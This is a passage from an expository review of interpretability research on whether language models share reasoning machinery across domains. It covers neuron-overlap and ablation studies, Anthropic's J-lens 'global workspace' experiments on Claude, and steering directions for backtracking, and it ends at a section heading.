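Early work found a lot of reuse. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compared two tasks in GPT-2 Medium. In the name task described earlier, the model has to complete a sentence about Mary and John with the right name. In the other, it reads about a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and has to give the pencil's color. The researchers replaced attention heads' activity with their activity on altered versions of each problem, and worked backwards from the heads that most affected the answer.

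Of the 32 most important heads, 25 served both tasks. In each task, some heads detect that a word has appeared before, and later heads copy one of the listed words into the answer. The model got 49.6 percent of the colors right, but accuracy rose to 93.7 percent when the researchers adjusted four heads to behave more as they do in the name task. This improvement is much better evidence of a common function than overlap alone. But both tasks require the model to copy one item from a list, so the shared circuit may be a copying routine.

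A more varied set of tasks showed much less sharing. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) studied ten tasks in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Five tested grammar and word meaning, such as continuing "The keys on the cabinet" with "are". The other five used language for something else, such as remembering which box holds an apple or naming a year later than 1842.

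For each task, they looked for the smallest set of connections that could do most of the work alone. They let these connections carry information from the original problem, and made every other connection carry information from an altered one. They then calculated the circuit's faithfulness:

F = (c − a) / (m − a)

Here m is the intact model's score on the original problem, a is its score on the altered problem, and c is its score when only the circuit processes the original. Suppose the model scores "are" 4 points above "is" after "The keys on the cabinet" and 4 points below it after "The key on the cabinet". If the circuit alone scores "are" 3 points above "is" on the original, F is (3 + 4)/(4 + 4), or 0.875. Hanna and colleagues required F to be at least 0.85.

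The median Jaccard overlap between two tasks' circuits was only 0.11. For comparison, *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports average overlaps of 0.30 to 0.66 between circuits for variants of the same task. Hanna and colleagues found that even two grammar or word-meaning tasks overlapped by just 0.15. This is surprising because the human language network handles grammar and word meaning together, and the models do these tasks very well. If low overlap always meant separate systems, a model would have one system for verbs and another for pronouns.

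Hanna and colleagues therefore also ran each task on the other tasks' circuits. The median faithfulness was 0.11 between two grammar or word-meaning tasks and 0.14 between two of the other tasks. It was 0.01 or 0.05 when the tasks came from different groups, depending on which group supplied the circuit. All of these values are low, but when the researchers clustered the tasks by cross-task faithfulness, the grammar and word-meaning tasks formed their own group. So circuits can overlap in function even when they share few connections.

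Whole MLP blocks are too large to show whether tasks share a reasoning system. Every circuit that Hanna and colleagues found included every MLP block. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that in Gemma-3-12B, any two of the rating tasks it tested shared about half or more of their components, and treats this as a sign of a common evaluator. But Li and Subramani found an average overlap of 0.56 between different tasks' circuits at this level, so a search for shared reasoning has to look at individual neurons.

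### Han and colleagues' 46 tasks

Han and colleagues scored every MLP neuron in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families. Each of their 46 tasks consisted of minimal pairs, in which a small change to the problem changes the correct answer.

| Domain | Number of tasks | Original problem | Altered problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | "Some customers know these" (men) | "Some customers know this" (man) |
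| Formal reasoning | 20: nine in arithmetic, four in logic, seven in code and algorithms | 132 − 129 (3) | 130 − 129 (1) |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | A hollow rubber duck dropped into a bath (floats) | A heavy iron chain dropped into a swimming pool (sinks) |
| Social reasoning | 9 | Ali just won the competition (joyful) | Ali just lost the competition (sad) |

They kept only the pairs for which a model answered both versions correctly. If a model did this on fewer than 60 percent of a task's pairs, where guessing would give 25 percent, they dropped the task for that model.

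They then used attribution patching to score each neuron at the last token of the prompt. The score is the difference in the neuron's activity between the original and altered problems, multiplied by the effect of each unit of activity on the model's preference for the original problem's answer over the altered problem's answer. Suppose a neuron's activity is 5 when Ali wins and 2 when Ali loses, and each unit adds 0.1 to the preference for "joyful" over "sad". Its score is (5 − 2) × 0.1, or 0.3. A neuron with equal activity in both versions scores zero because of the blind spot described earlier.

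Han and colleagues added up each neuron's scores over all the pairs in a task and selected the highest-scoring 0.1 percent of the model's MLP neurons. That gave each task between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons, depending on the model. They then measured the Jaccard overlap between the neuron sets for each pair of tasks.

They also used counterfactual ablation to test whether the neurons selected for one task mattered for another. For example, they could select neurons with the floating-and-sinking task, give the model the sentence about Ali winning, and set those neurons to the activity they would have if Ali had lost. If the model then answered "sad", the neurons would carry information about emotions as well as buoyancy. The researchers did this for all 2,070 ordered pairs of different tasks (46 × 45).

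### Four groups of neurons

The neurons for two tasks overlapped by an average of 12.9 percent when the tasks came from the same domain and 3.0 percent when they came from different domains. Ablating neurons from another task in the same domain lowered accuracy by 25.9 points, while ablating neurons from a task in a different domain lowered it by only 2.5 points. Both differences appeared in all six models.

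The researchers also had an algorithm sort the tasks into four groups using only the overlaps. Its groups closely matched the four domains, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the score expected by chance.

| Domain | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Points lost on the domain's own tasks | Points lost on other domains' tasks | Points lost on this domain's tasks when ablating other domains' neurons |
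|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Physical | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

The evidence for a separate social system is the weakest. Ablating neurons from other social tasks lowered the score on a social task by 7.9 points, compared with 3.7 points for neurons from other domains. The difference is in the expected direction, but neither ablation comparison for this domain was statistically significant (p = 0.074 and p = 0.146). The nine social tasks may have less in common than the tasks in other domains. They range from inferring whether Ali believes a candle is in the bakery to judging whether it is appropriate to open a sibling's package.

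Han and colleagues link the formal reasoning tasks to the MD network. Arithmetic and code draw on many of the same model neurons, as the brain evidence would predict. The match with the human network is approximate, because the group also includes logic, and harder deductions did not increase MD activity in Kean and colleagues' brain scans.

If these neurons were a general system that other kinds of reasoning depended on, ablating them should also have damaged physical and social reasoning. But scores in the other domains fell by an average of only 3.0 points, less than the 4.1-point drop after ablating physical reasoning neurons. The MD-like tasks therefore form one module beside the others, with no sign that the others depend on it. This agrees with the evidence that people use separate brain networks for intuitive physics and for understanding other minds. The comparison with the brain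 is incomplete, however. Han and colleagues did not compare easy and hard versions of a task, so we don't know whether the formal neurons matter more as problems get harder.

### Could the groups reflect topics or answers?

Physical problems mention objects and materials, while social problems mention people and feelings. Neurons that respond to these subjects could produce four groups without doing any reasoning.

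To check whether the datasets created the pattern, Han and colleagues ran the same analysis on GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters. It answered both versions correctly for 77 percent of language pairs, but for only 3 percent of formal pairs, 5 percent of physical pairs and 9 percent of social pairs. The three reasoning rates are below chance because GPT-2 tended to prefer the same answer for both versions. Its neurons for language were separate from those for reasoning, but its neurons for the three kinds of reasoning were not clearly separate from each other.

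This rules out the simplest artifact, that the pairs would produce four groups in any model. It is weaker evidence about large models, because GPT-2 barely distinguished the two versions of each reasoning problem, which left little difference for its attribution scores to measure. A better control would give a large model the same texts with an easier question, such as who took part in the competition. If the same neurons mattered for that question, they would probably be responding to the texts' subject.

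Han and colleagues also measured how similar the tasks' prompts were in four ways, from counting words to comparing the meanings of whole sentences. Grouping tasks by the best of these measures matched the four domains with an index of 0.39, half the figure for neuron overlap. Two tasks from the same domain still shared more neurons than the similarity of their prompts predicted. But the estimated effect of domain was only 0.14 with the sentence-level measure, compared with 0.38 to 0.47 with the other three. Similar content seems to explain a good part of the pattern but not all of it.

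These controls compare the prompts, not the answers. At the last token, the model is about to write a number in most arithmetic tasks, "floats" or "sinks" in a physical task, and an emotion in several social ones. Neurons that promote numbers could therefore rank highly across the arithmetic tasks even if they did none of the calculation.

*Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) provides some evidence against this explanation. The researchers compared the circuits for calculating 2 * 1 + 3 in digits, calculating it in words, and writing the expression out in words. The circuits for the two calculations were relatively similar, although one answer was "5" and the other "five". The circuit for writing out the expression was less similar to either, even though it also produced number words. But in Llama-3.1-8B, the writing-out circuit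 could also do the calculations reasonably well. The researchers suspect it included unnecessary connections, because the effect shrank when they used smaller circuits.

The format of the questions is another possible cause. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template, with two solved examples followed by a new case, and three social tasks use a similar one. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) describes this problem in a comparison of two tasks with yes-or-no answers, where the parts of the model used in both could be weighing the evidence or just processing the answer. One way to test this would be to ask a physical question with a numerical answer, such as how many of a rubber duck, an iron chain and a cork will float. If the model still relied on the physical neurons, the groups would reflect more than the type of answer.

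### How much overlap would chance produce?

An overlap of 3.0 percent sounds negligible, but it is far more than two random sets would have. Suppose each set contains a fraction p of all neurons. On average, the sets share a fraction p² and together cover 2p − p², so their expected Jaccard overlap is approximately

p² / (2p − p²) = p / (2 − p)

For p = 0.001, the overlap expected by chance is 0.05 percent, so the overlap between domains is about 60 times chance. In Mistral-Small-24B, two tasks from different domains share roughly 80 of their 1,311 neurons, and two tasks from the same domain share roughly 260. Two random sets of the same size would share about one.

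Han and colleagues repeated the analysis with smaller and larger sets. The overlaps below are averages over six models, while the ablation results come from Qwen2.5-32B alone.

| Neurons selected | Overlap within domains | Overlap between domains | Overlap by chance | Between domains, relative to chance | Points lost within domains | Points lost between domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 0.025% | 96 times | 15.0 | 1.2 |
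| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 0.05% | 60 times | 18.3 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 0.5% | 9 times | 29.0 | 6.2 |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 2.6% | 4 times | 43.0 | 16.6 |

The chance calculation assumes that every neuron is equally likely to appear in a set, but the reasoning neurons were concentrated in the middle and later layers. If all tasks drew from the same third of the neurons, chance alone would produce an overlap of 0.15 percent for the 0.1 percent sets and 8.1 percent for the 5 percent sets. The observed overlap of 3.0 percent in the small sets would still be 20 times chance, but the 10.2 percent in the large sets would be only slightly above it. Tasks using the same layers could therefore explain much of the overlap in the large sets, but probably not in the small ones.

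We also shouldn't expect tasks that share a mechanism to use exactly the same neurons. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models the same sums in digits and in words. Using the top 1 percent of neurons, the sets for digits overlapped by 14.5 percent with those for English, 7.8 percent with those for Spanish and 6.9 percent with those for Italian. The 4.7 percent overlap between tasks from different domains is not far below the 6.9 percent for identical sums in digits and Italian.

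However, the models' median accuracy was only 6.8 percent on the Italian sums, compared with 87.4 percent in digits. Models whose English and digit circuits overlapped more also did better in English (r = 0.75), so the low overlap in Italian may mean that the models often failed to use their arithmetic circuits at all. If so, overlap is a more meaningful measure, but the Italian result is a poor benchmark for the overlap between two tasks that a model can solve.

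The choice of method also affects which neurons are found. When Li and Subramani used two attribution methods on the same task, the resulting sets of neurons overlapped by only 0.16. Han and colleagues measured the 12.9 and 3.0 percent figures in the same way, so the two can be compared, but neither measures what proportion of a model's reasoning machinery is shared.

### A small common core?

The neurons that two domains share could belong to a small group that every domain uses, or they could differ from pair to pair. Han and colleagues' average overlaps fit both possibilities, but only a group used by every domain would be a shared reasoning system. If the shared neurons differ from pair to pair, no neuron would need to serve every domain, as in Thomson's account of test scores.

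*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) compares the neurons that matter for arithmetic in symbols, in computer code and in word problems. As these sets of neurons grew, the overlap between them peaked and then declined. This suggests a compact core of arithmetic neurons, because a large pool of generic neurons should make the overlap rise steadily.

The overlap between Han and colleagues' domains rises steadily from 2.4 to 10.2 percent as the sets grow, which by this standard suggests generic neurons. But chance overlap also rises with set size, and relative to chance, the overlap is greatest in the smallest sets, where a common core should be easiest to see. The size of the overlap alone therefore can't show whether the shared neurons are generic or form a common core.

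The ablation results make an important shared core less likely. If the most important neurons for arithmetic included ones that social reasoning also needed, ablating the arithmetic set should have substantially hurt performance on social tasks. On average, ablating one domain's neurons hurt performance in other domains only slightly. A core could still exist if other neurons can take over its function, or if each neuron in it matters only a little. Han and colleagues could test this by finding the neurons that rank highly in all four domains, then ablating only those.

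### Weak sharing or general damage?

The results of the larger ablations are more compatible with a shared system. When Han and colleagues ablated the top 5 percent of neurons for a task in Qwen2.5-32B, about 88,000 neurons, accuracy on tasks in other domains fell by 16.6 points, almost 40 percent of the 43.0-point drop within the same domain. When they ablated the top 0.1 percent, the drop in other domains was 11 percent of the drop within the same domain.

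One explanation is that many neurons each contribute a little to several kinds of reasoning. None would rank near the top for any single task, so the smaller sets would miss most of them, even if they were essential as a group.

The other explanation is that changing so many neurons harms performance on almost any task. Counterfactual ablation of enough neurons should push the model toward the wrong answer even if no group of neurons has a general role in reasoning.

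At the 5 percent threshold, two tasks from the same domain share roughly a quarter of their neurons, and two from different domains share a little under a fifth. This difference is too small to explain why the damage was 2.6 times as large within domains as between them. The neurons that tasks share within a domain must therefore matter more, on average, than the ones they share between domains.

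The language ablation described earlier, which caused grammatical errors but spared reasoning, also targeted the top 5 percent of neurons. This single example suggests that an ablation of this size need not disable the whole model. But language is the most separate of the four domains, so we can infer little from it about whether physical and social reasoning share weak contributors.

Han and colleagues did not report a control that ablates random neurons. Such a control would need neurons whose activity changes about as much between the original and altered problems as that of the selected neurons. If ablating them also caused a drop of about 17 points, general damage would be the better explanation. If the drop were only 2 or 3 points, weak sharing would deserve much more attention.

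### Units that matter for every task

A different score can detect parts whose activity is the same in both versions of a problem. In *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*, Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026) multiplied each unit's activity by its effect on the probability of the correct answer. The product estimates how that probability would change if the unit's activity were set to zero, and calculating it doesn't require an altered problem. They studied units in the attention and MLP layers of seven models on seven tasks: three legal exams, mathematics, medicine, physical common sense and translation.

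In six of the seven models, some units ranked in the top 0.5 percent for all seven tasks. Llama-3.1-8B had 2,055 such units, more than a third of each task's set, while GPT-OSS-20B had none. Seven sets chosen independently at random would almost never share even one unit.

In Llama, OLMo and the two Qwen models, setting one task's units to zero often destroyed performance on nearly all the other tasks. When the researchers kept the common units and ablated only the rest, the damage was mostly limited to the task used to select those units. Losing the common units therefore seems to cause the widespread failures.

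They are probably not a reasoning system, because they were just as important for translation. Scores on multiple-choice questions also fell close to zero, well below guessing, which suggests that the models could no longer produce a usable answer. In Gemma-3-12B, 1,310 units ranked highly for every task. Ablating any one task's set removed all 1,310, but tended to leave the other tasks largely intact. Units can therefore rank highly for a task even when the model can do that task without them.

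Onami and colleagues' results show that the choice of score affects how much sharing a search finds. To look specifically for reasoning, researchers could discard the units that also matter for translating or copying a sentence. They could then check whether ablating the remaining shared units impairs reasoning in every domain.

### Parts of the model outside the search

Han and colleagues examined only MLP neurons and scored them only at the last token of the prompt. Attention heads carried out the steps that Merullo and colleagues traced in both of their tasks, as well as the lookbacks that connect Carla, the cup and the coffee. Heads like these could be used in several domains without appearing in Han and colleagues' results. A model may also do some of its reasoning at earlier tokens, and at the last one it might only have to turn a result into a word. In that case, it would be unsurprising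 to find separate neurons for numbers, physical outcomes and emotions.

Adding up scores over a whole task could hide other shared neurons. A neuron that mattered for a few difficult problems in every domain could have a low total in each. In Li and Subramani's study, neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples typically made up only about 4 percent of those selected for any one example.

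The problems were also short, and the models answered them without writing out any reasoning. In Duncan's account, the MD network assembles the content of each step in a complex task. Adding two numbers or saying whether a duck floats requires little such assembly. A model working through a long problem has to choose what to do next, keep track of intermediate results and notice mistakes, and it might use the same components to do this in mathematics as in a story about people. Even on short problems, separate neurons could write their results in a common format, as *Verbalizable Representations* suggests they do in Claude.

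## A shared format for intermediate results in Claude

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Anthropic's July 2026 study of Claude, Gurnee and colleagues looked for a common format rather than common neurons. They identified internal states that make the model more likely to say particular words, then tested whether Claude reasons with these states even when it never says the words.

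### A workspace for content

The study takes its hypothesis from global workspace theory, an account of how information becomes available for deliberate use in the brain. The independent explainer *J-Space* (2026) credits Bernard Baars with originating the theory and Stanislas Dehaene and Jean-Pierre Changeux with later developing neuroscientific versions of it. In this theory, many specialized processes run in parallel and largely in isolation. A few of their results enter a limited-capacity workspace, which broadcasts them to the other processes. For example, once you have recognized a spider, you can name it, recall how many legs it has or decide to leave the room.

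Global workspace theory is about which information the brain makes widely available, while Duncan's account of the MD network is about how the brain assembles each step of a task. In the month problem, a workspace would make the intermediate result, 14, available to any process that needed it. An MD-like system would select the next step, which is to convert 14 into a month. A model could have either without the other, so evidence of a workspace would support a shared reasoning system in the sense of a common format, but would not show that the model has a counterpart of the MD network.

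Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that Claude reproduces the brain's architecture. In global workspace theory, the brain's workspace depends on signals that loop between regions, but a transformer passes information through its layers in one direction. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* considers the findings significant whether or not the analogy holds.

### How the J-lens turns activity into words

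The researchers' method is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It starts with the residual-stream vector h at some layer l and token position t. A small change to this vector alters the final layer's vector at the same position and at later ones. The Jacobian is the matrix of these rates of change, with one entry for each pair of units. The researchers averaged it over many positions in 1,000 samples of ordinary text:

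Jₗ = E[∂h_final(t′) / ∂hₗ(t)], averaged over texts, positions t and positions t′ ≥ t

In a single text, a change might make a word more likely for reasons specific to that text. Averaging keeps the effects that hold across contexts. Including later positions lets the lens detect words the model might say later as well as the one it is about to say.

To read an internal state, the researchers multiply it by this matrix and then apply the model's usual last steps:

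lens(hₗ) = softmax(W norm(Jₗhₗ))

Here norm rescales the vector, W is the fixed matrix that gives every possible token a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words.

Suppose the residual stream had only two units, and W turned the first into a score for "August" and the second into a score for "spider". At a middle layer, the activity is (3, 0). The logit lens, a simpler method, applies W directly and gives "August". But if later layers usually move the content of the first unit into the second, Jₗ changes (3, 0) into (0, 3), and the J-lens gives "spider". The correction matters most in earlier layers, where the model's format differs more from the one it uses for output.

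The method also gives every token in the vocabulary its own direction in the residual stream. A token ranks highly when the model's activity points strongly along its direction.

### About 25 words at a time

A model has more tokens in its vocabulary than units in its residual stream, so combinations of word directions could reproduce almost any internal state. Gurnee and colleagues therefore defined the J-space as the set of states built from only a few word directions, each with a positive weight:

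h ≈ a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₖvₖ, with every a ≥ 0 and k usually no more than 25

Here each v is one word's direction. To choose a limit, the researchers added word directions one at a time until the next one improved the approximation no more than a random direction would. In the middle layers, this typically happened at about 25 directions.

Those 25 directions never accounted for more than 10 percent of the variation in activity beyond what random directions explained. The J-space is a set of patterns across the same units that also carry grammar, bookkeeping and everything else, so, as *J-Space* points out, the 10 percent figure doesn't mean that it occupies a tenth of the model's units.

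Several of the 25 words can come from a single idea. After Claude read only the word "shark", for example, the lens listed "whale", "fish" and "ocean". When the researchers gave Claude long lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read so far were present at any point across all the middle layers combined, and a single layer held one or two. Some kinds of content also compete for space. When Claude copied a sentence while thinking about citrus fruits and working out 3² − 2, the fruit and the answer rarely appeared at the same token. Two unrelated topics, such as fruit and farm animals, did not compete this way.

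### Swapping a spider for an ant

A word in the readout could be a by-product of the model's reasoning, so the researchers replaced words and checked whether the answer changed to match. They prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 with "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the J-lens at intermediate layers, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced "spider" with "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6.

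The swap first measures how much of each word's direction is present, then exchanges the two amounts. If the activity contains 5 parts "spider" and 1 part "ant", the new activity is

h′ = h − 4v_spider + 4v_ant

Everything outside these two directions stays the same. The researchers made the exchange at every token position and across a range of layers.

The J-lens selects directions by their average effect on the model's output, so some effect here is unsurprising. But a direction that only promoted its own word would have made Claude answer "ant". The answer "6" means that a later computation used "ant" as its input. As in Feucht and colleagues' transplant of a sum into a question about months, the experiment produced the particular wrong answer that was predicted.

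Swaps also worked in quite different tasks. When Claude was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "night", "fight" appeared in the lens before the second line began. Replacing it with "light" changed the ending from "coming fight" to "morning light", so the planned rhyme had also influenced the word before it. In another test, Claude had to repeat its last choice if the outcome had made it happy and switch if the outcome had made it sad. Swapping the directions for repeating and switching reversed its choice.

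The researchers ran a larger test on 50 factual questions, each with one unspoken intermediate step. They replaced the intermediate with a random alternative from the same category, and counted the swap as a success if the answer matching the replacement became the model's most likely output. Swaps succeeded in 54 percent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

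Another possible explanation for these results is that the direction for "spider" contains some of the direction for "8", so the swap changes the answer directly. To test this, the researchers compared swaps of the intermediate with swaps of the answer at different depths. The intermediate swaps took effect about 17 percent earlier, which suggests that the model used the intermediate before it had worked out the answer.

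### Does the rest of the representation matter?

Claude might also represent "spider" outside the J-space, in a form that works just as well. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues built representations of intermediate concepts without using the J-lens. To represent China, for example, they averaged the model's activity over prompts that implied China in different ways and asked different things about it. They then subtracted the average activity across all the intermediate concepts.

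They split each representation into a J-space part, made from 25 word directions, and a remainder. The J-space part typically explained only 10 to 15 percent of the representation's variance. The table shows how often, across 90 prompts, swapping each part changed the answer to match the new concept.

| Part swapped | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Word directions from the J-lens | 60% |
| J-space part of the representation | 61% |
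| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space activity held fixed | 6% |

The last row helps explain the 28 percent. When the researchers changed the remainder, later layers could compute the new concept and write it into the J-space. Holding the J-space activity at its original values prevented this and removed most of the effect. For these questions, the J-space seems to be a necessary part of the path from the intermediate result to the answer, but the swaps fail almost 40 percent of the time, which leaves a good deal unexplained.

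The difference was larger when Claude only had to report a thought. The researchers asked it to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Swapping the J-space parts of two concepts put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent when they swapped the remainders.

### One swap, sixteen questions

A shared format should let different processes use the same content. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by swapping "France" for "China" in several questions about France. The same edit changed the answer from Paris to Beijing for the capital, from French to Chinese for the language, and from Europe to Asia for the continent. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the study, argues that the answers would not all have changed together if each type of question relied on its own representation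 of the country.

The full test covered countries, months, animals and number words. Each category had four concepts, which give 12 ordered pairs to swap, and four types of question. Across the four categories, that made 12 × 4 × 4 = 192 trials. The swap produced the right new answer in 76 of them (40 percent). At double strength, which subtracts and adds twice as much of each direction, it succeeded in 101 (53 percent).

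Success rates varied widely by category. Swaps succeeded in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none of the 48 with number words. They succeeded in 34 of the 96 trials with months and animals, more often with months. Success depended on how strongly the original concept's direction was present before the swap, which was strongest for countries and weakest for number words. In many failures, the model kept its original answer but ranked the new one not far behind, which suggests that the edit was too weak.

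The failure with number words is important because arithmetic is central to the MD network. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that Claude may compute with small numbers outside the J-space, or may represent them in a form that doesn't match the directions for the corresponding words. In other experiments, numbers did appear in the J-space and could affect Claude's answers. As Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the values 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the J-lens in that order. When Claude had to say how many characters were in a line, replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed its answer from 46 to 65. When it had to give the first letter of the number instead, the answer changed from "F" to "S".

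The broadcast test is good evidence that several processes can use one representation of a country. It is weaker evidence for a shared reasoning system, because each set of four questions concerned a single category and the clearest successes were on simple facts about countries. The rhyme, choice and character count add other kinds of task, but each used different content. A more demanding test would use the same content in different domains. For instance, if a model works out that a cup is empty and uses that result to predict both what Carla believes and whether the cup will float, a single swap of that result should change both answers.

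### The same fact, used in two ways

Information can appear in the J-space without the current task depending on it. The researchers showed Claude eight passages without naming the language, and swapped that language for another in the J-space. When they swapped Spanish for French, Claude said a Spanish passage was in French. Asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, it answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, and it still detected when a French sentence interrupted the Spanish.

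"Spanish" was about equally common in the readout for all these tasks. Claude therefore needed the J-space to name the language or use it in a new question, but could use the same fact without it when writing. In the character-counting experiment, numbers were almost absent from the readout when Claude continued the text with lines of the same length, and swapping numbers did not change where Claude broke the line.

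This resembles the MD network's limited role in habitual tasks. It also means a word in the J-lens only suggests what the model is using, and researchers need to intervene to confirm it.

### Where the format appears, and what connects to it

The J-space is active mainly in the middle of the model. Gurnee and colleagues place the workspace between about 38% and 92% of the way through the model's layers. Earlier readouts are mostly noise, and later ones mostly match the word the model is about to write. Within the workspace, the same concept often persists over several tokens.

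Those boundaries could be an artifact of the lens, so the researchers also looked for a change at layer 38 without the lens. They replaced a country's name in a sentence with a mixture of the input vectors for two countries. In early layers, the model's activity shifted gradually as they changed the proportions of the mixture. From around layer 38, it stayed close to the pattern for one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. Something seems to change at that depth, although the early layers might still hold verbal content in a form the lens can't read.

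The model's weights provide a different kind of evidence. The researchers measured how strongly the next MLP block responds to a direction v compared with random directions r of the same length:

gain(v) = ‖MLP(v)‖ / median ‖MLP(r)‖

The gain for word directions rose to about 10 in the workspace layers, while the gain for the directions that individual neurons write stayed near 1. The measure is approximate because it applies each direction alone, whereas real activity mixes many directions.

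Individual neurons also connected disproportionately to the J-space. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activity into many recurring features, and sorted the features into six equal groups by how closely they matched the J-space. In some layers, up to 42 percent of neurons had input weights that best matched a feature in the top group, compared with 6 percent for the bottom group. An even spread would give 17 percent. Neurons' output weights followed the same pattern, but it peaked in later layers. According to Anthropic's summary, in some parts of the network about a hundred times as many components read from and write to J-space patterns as do so for ordinary patterns.

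Some attention heads also specialize in copying word directions from one token position to another. When the researchers ablated the 1 percent of workspace heads that did this best, the rate at which Claude reported injected concepts fell from 54 to 9 percent. Ablating random heads in the same layers did not reduce the rate.

A common format needs wide connections, but those connections don't show which tasks the connected neurons serve. Researchers could test for a shared format more directly by taking the neurons that Han and colleagues selected for formal, physical and social reasoning and measuring whether all three groups read from the same word directions. They would not need access to Claude, because Neuronpedia's *jacobian lens* offers ready-made lenses for 36 open models, including models from the Llama and Qwen families that Han and colleagues studied. If the three groups did use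 the same directions, the models would have separate neurons for each kind of reasoning but a shared format for intermediate results.

### What the lens misses

The J-lens can only identify concepts that have a single token. "Blackmail" shows up as "black", and "photosynthesis" as "phot", so a reader has to guess the rest. Swaps of multi-token concepts fail for the same reason. Exchanging the first tokens of "Tchaikovsky" and "Beethoven" did not change Claude's answer about the nationality of *Swan Lake*'s composer.

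Gurnee and colleagues partly solved this with a "template lens", which derives a direction from passages that lead up to a chosen word. Swapping the two composers with this lens changed the answer from "Russian" to "German". *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) tested another method in five models and 2,400 trials. Swaps made with that method promoted the answer that matched the new concept in 28 to 61 percent of trials, depending on the model and the lens, compared with 7 to 28 percent for a template lens. The single-token limit therefore seems to come more from the original lens than from the models.

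A harder problem is that the J-lens produces a list of words without showing how they relate. In the story about Carla's cup, a readout of "Carla", "Bob", "coffee" and "beer" would not show who believes what. The lookbacks Prakash and colleagues found show that models store such links, so the J-space may carry only some of the information needed to reason about beliefs. Gurnee and colleagues suspect the workspace has further structure their method can't detect.

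The researchers also could not interpret some readouts. They don't know what causes a concept to enter the J-space, and they can't reliably predict which tasks will depend on it.

Evidence from other models is promising but more limited. *J-Space* reran a version of the spider example on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, and found "spiders" at the top of the J-lens in layers 22 to 24 of 34. This reproduced the readout but not the swap. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) used a related lens on vision-language models. In 40 questions that started with a picture of a flag, replacing the country's representation could redirect an answer about its capital. Neuronpedia notes that in smaller models, swaps easily overshoot and work better when applied to fewer layers.

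### Does a signal to reconsider work across subjects?

The J-space experiments mostly concern the content of a reasoning step. Other researchers have looked for directions that influence which step comes next, which is closer to Duncan's account of the MD network. Many of these studies examine backtracking, in which a model reasoning in writing stops to check or revise its work, often with a word such as "Wait".

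Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, found a direction that made three models backtrack more when added to the residual stream and less when subtracted. They built it from 500 tasks in ten categories, including logic, spatial reasoning and creative problem solving, and it worked on 50 new tasks. Because they pooled the categories, the experiment can't show whether a direction learned from one subject would work in another.

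Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, tested this more directly. They used three models with 32 billion parameters and five sets of questions, three in mathematics and two in science and general knowledge. Each time a model reached a possible answer, they asked it to rate its confidence from 0 to 9. For each set of questions, they subtracted the average activity at low ratings from the average at high ratings:

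v_conf = mean(h | high confidence) − mean(h | low confidence)

The five directions were nearly parallel in every model, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.85 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions). Part of this similarity may come from the identical wording of the confidence question, since the researchers recorded the activity at its last token.

The steering results avoid that problem. Cheng and colleagues added or subtracted a direction right after a possible answer, with no confidence question present. They tested this on 500 answers drawn equally from the five sets. In Qwen3-32B, subtracting the direction learned from competition mathematics raised the probability of a backtracking word by 42 percentage points, and adding it lowered the probability by 22. In each model, the best direction came from a mathematics set, and it did better on nearly all the other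 sets than each set's own direction.

The effects lasted beyond the next word. When the model was partway through its reasoning, adding the confidence direction throughout the rest of the response shortened it by an average of 1,323 tokens. Subtracting the direction made the response 2,511 tokens longer. Neither change reduced accuracy much.

These results are good evidence that a direction learned in mathematics can affect reasoning about science. They don't show that it would work for questions about beliefs or everyday physical events, because all five sets consist of exam-style problems. The models may also not rely on this direction much without intervention. In one of the three models, its natural strength was unrelated to whether the model settled on its answer, although it predicted the probability of a backtracking word.

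Cheng and colleagues also built a second direction for backtracking by comparing answers that ended the reasoning with answers that didn't. It influenced backtracking about as strongly as the confidence direction, but the two were almost unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.03 in the layers where the confidence direction worked best. The second direction also had little effect on the confidence that models reported. A model could therefore use the same "keep checking" signal across many subjects and still have several ways to determine when to stop.

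## What fails when the shared format is suppressed

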